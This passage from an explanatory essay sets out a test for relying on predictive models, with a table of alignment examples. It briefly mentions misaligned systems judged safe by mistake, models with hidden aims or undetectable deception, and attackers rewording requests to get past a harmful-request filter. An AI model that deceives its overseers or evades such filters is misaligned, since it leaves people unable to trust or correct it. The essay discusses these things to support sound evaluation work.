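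The agents lose their main advantage where no good measure exists. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could persuade people that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Honest mistakes can go unnoticed on tasks that people can't judge well.

### A test for relying on prediction

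Before relying on a predictive model, it helps to ask whether the decision will change the system it predicts, and whether anyone will be able to check outcomes on cases like those the model will be used on, early enough to correct a mistake.

| Changes the system? | Outcomes checkable? | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Taking an umbrella | Accurate forecasts on similar cases |
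| Yes | Yes | Training a small model to deceive less on varied benchmarks | Trials of the change, scored on measures kept out of the search |
| No | No | Judging from activations whether a model has hidden aims | A tested reason to expect the relation to hold in the new case |
| Yes | No | Retraining a model to stop deceptions that people can't detect | Trials where checking is possible, and a tested reason to expect the result to carry over |

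The answers can change over time. At first, using a filter to block harmful requests is much like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but attackers soon reword their requests to get past it. The filter's owner then has to keep testing it on new attacks.

When nobody can check the outcomes, a mechanism is useful only if people have tested it elsewhere, and even then it may fail in the new case, as Newton's theory did for Mercury's orbit. For a large language model, there is usually no mechanism that has been tested well enough. Its developers can still look for ways to check more outcomes, or avoid using the model for decisions whose outcomes they can't check.
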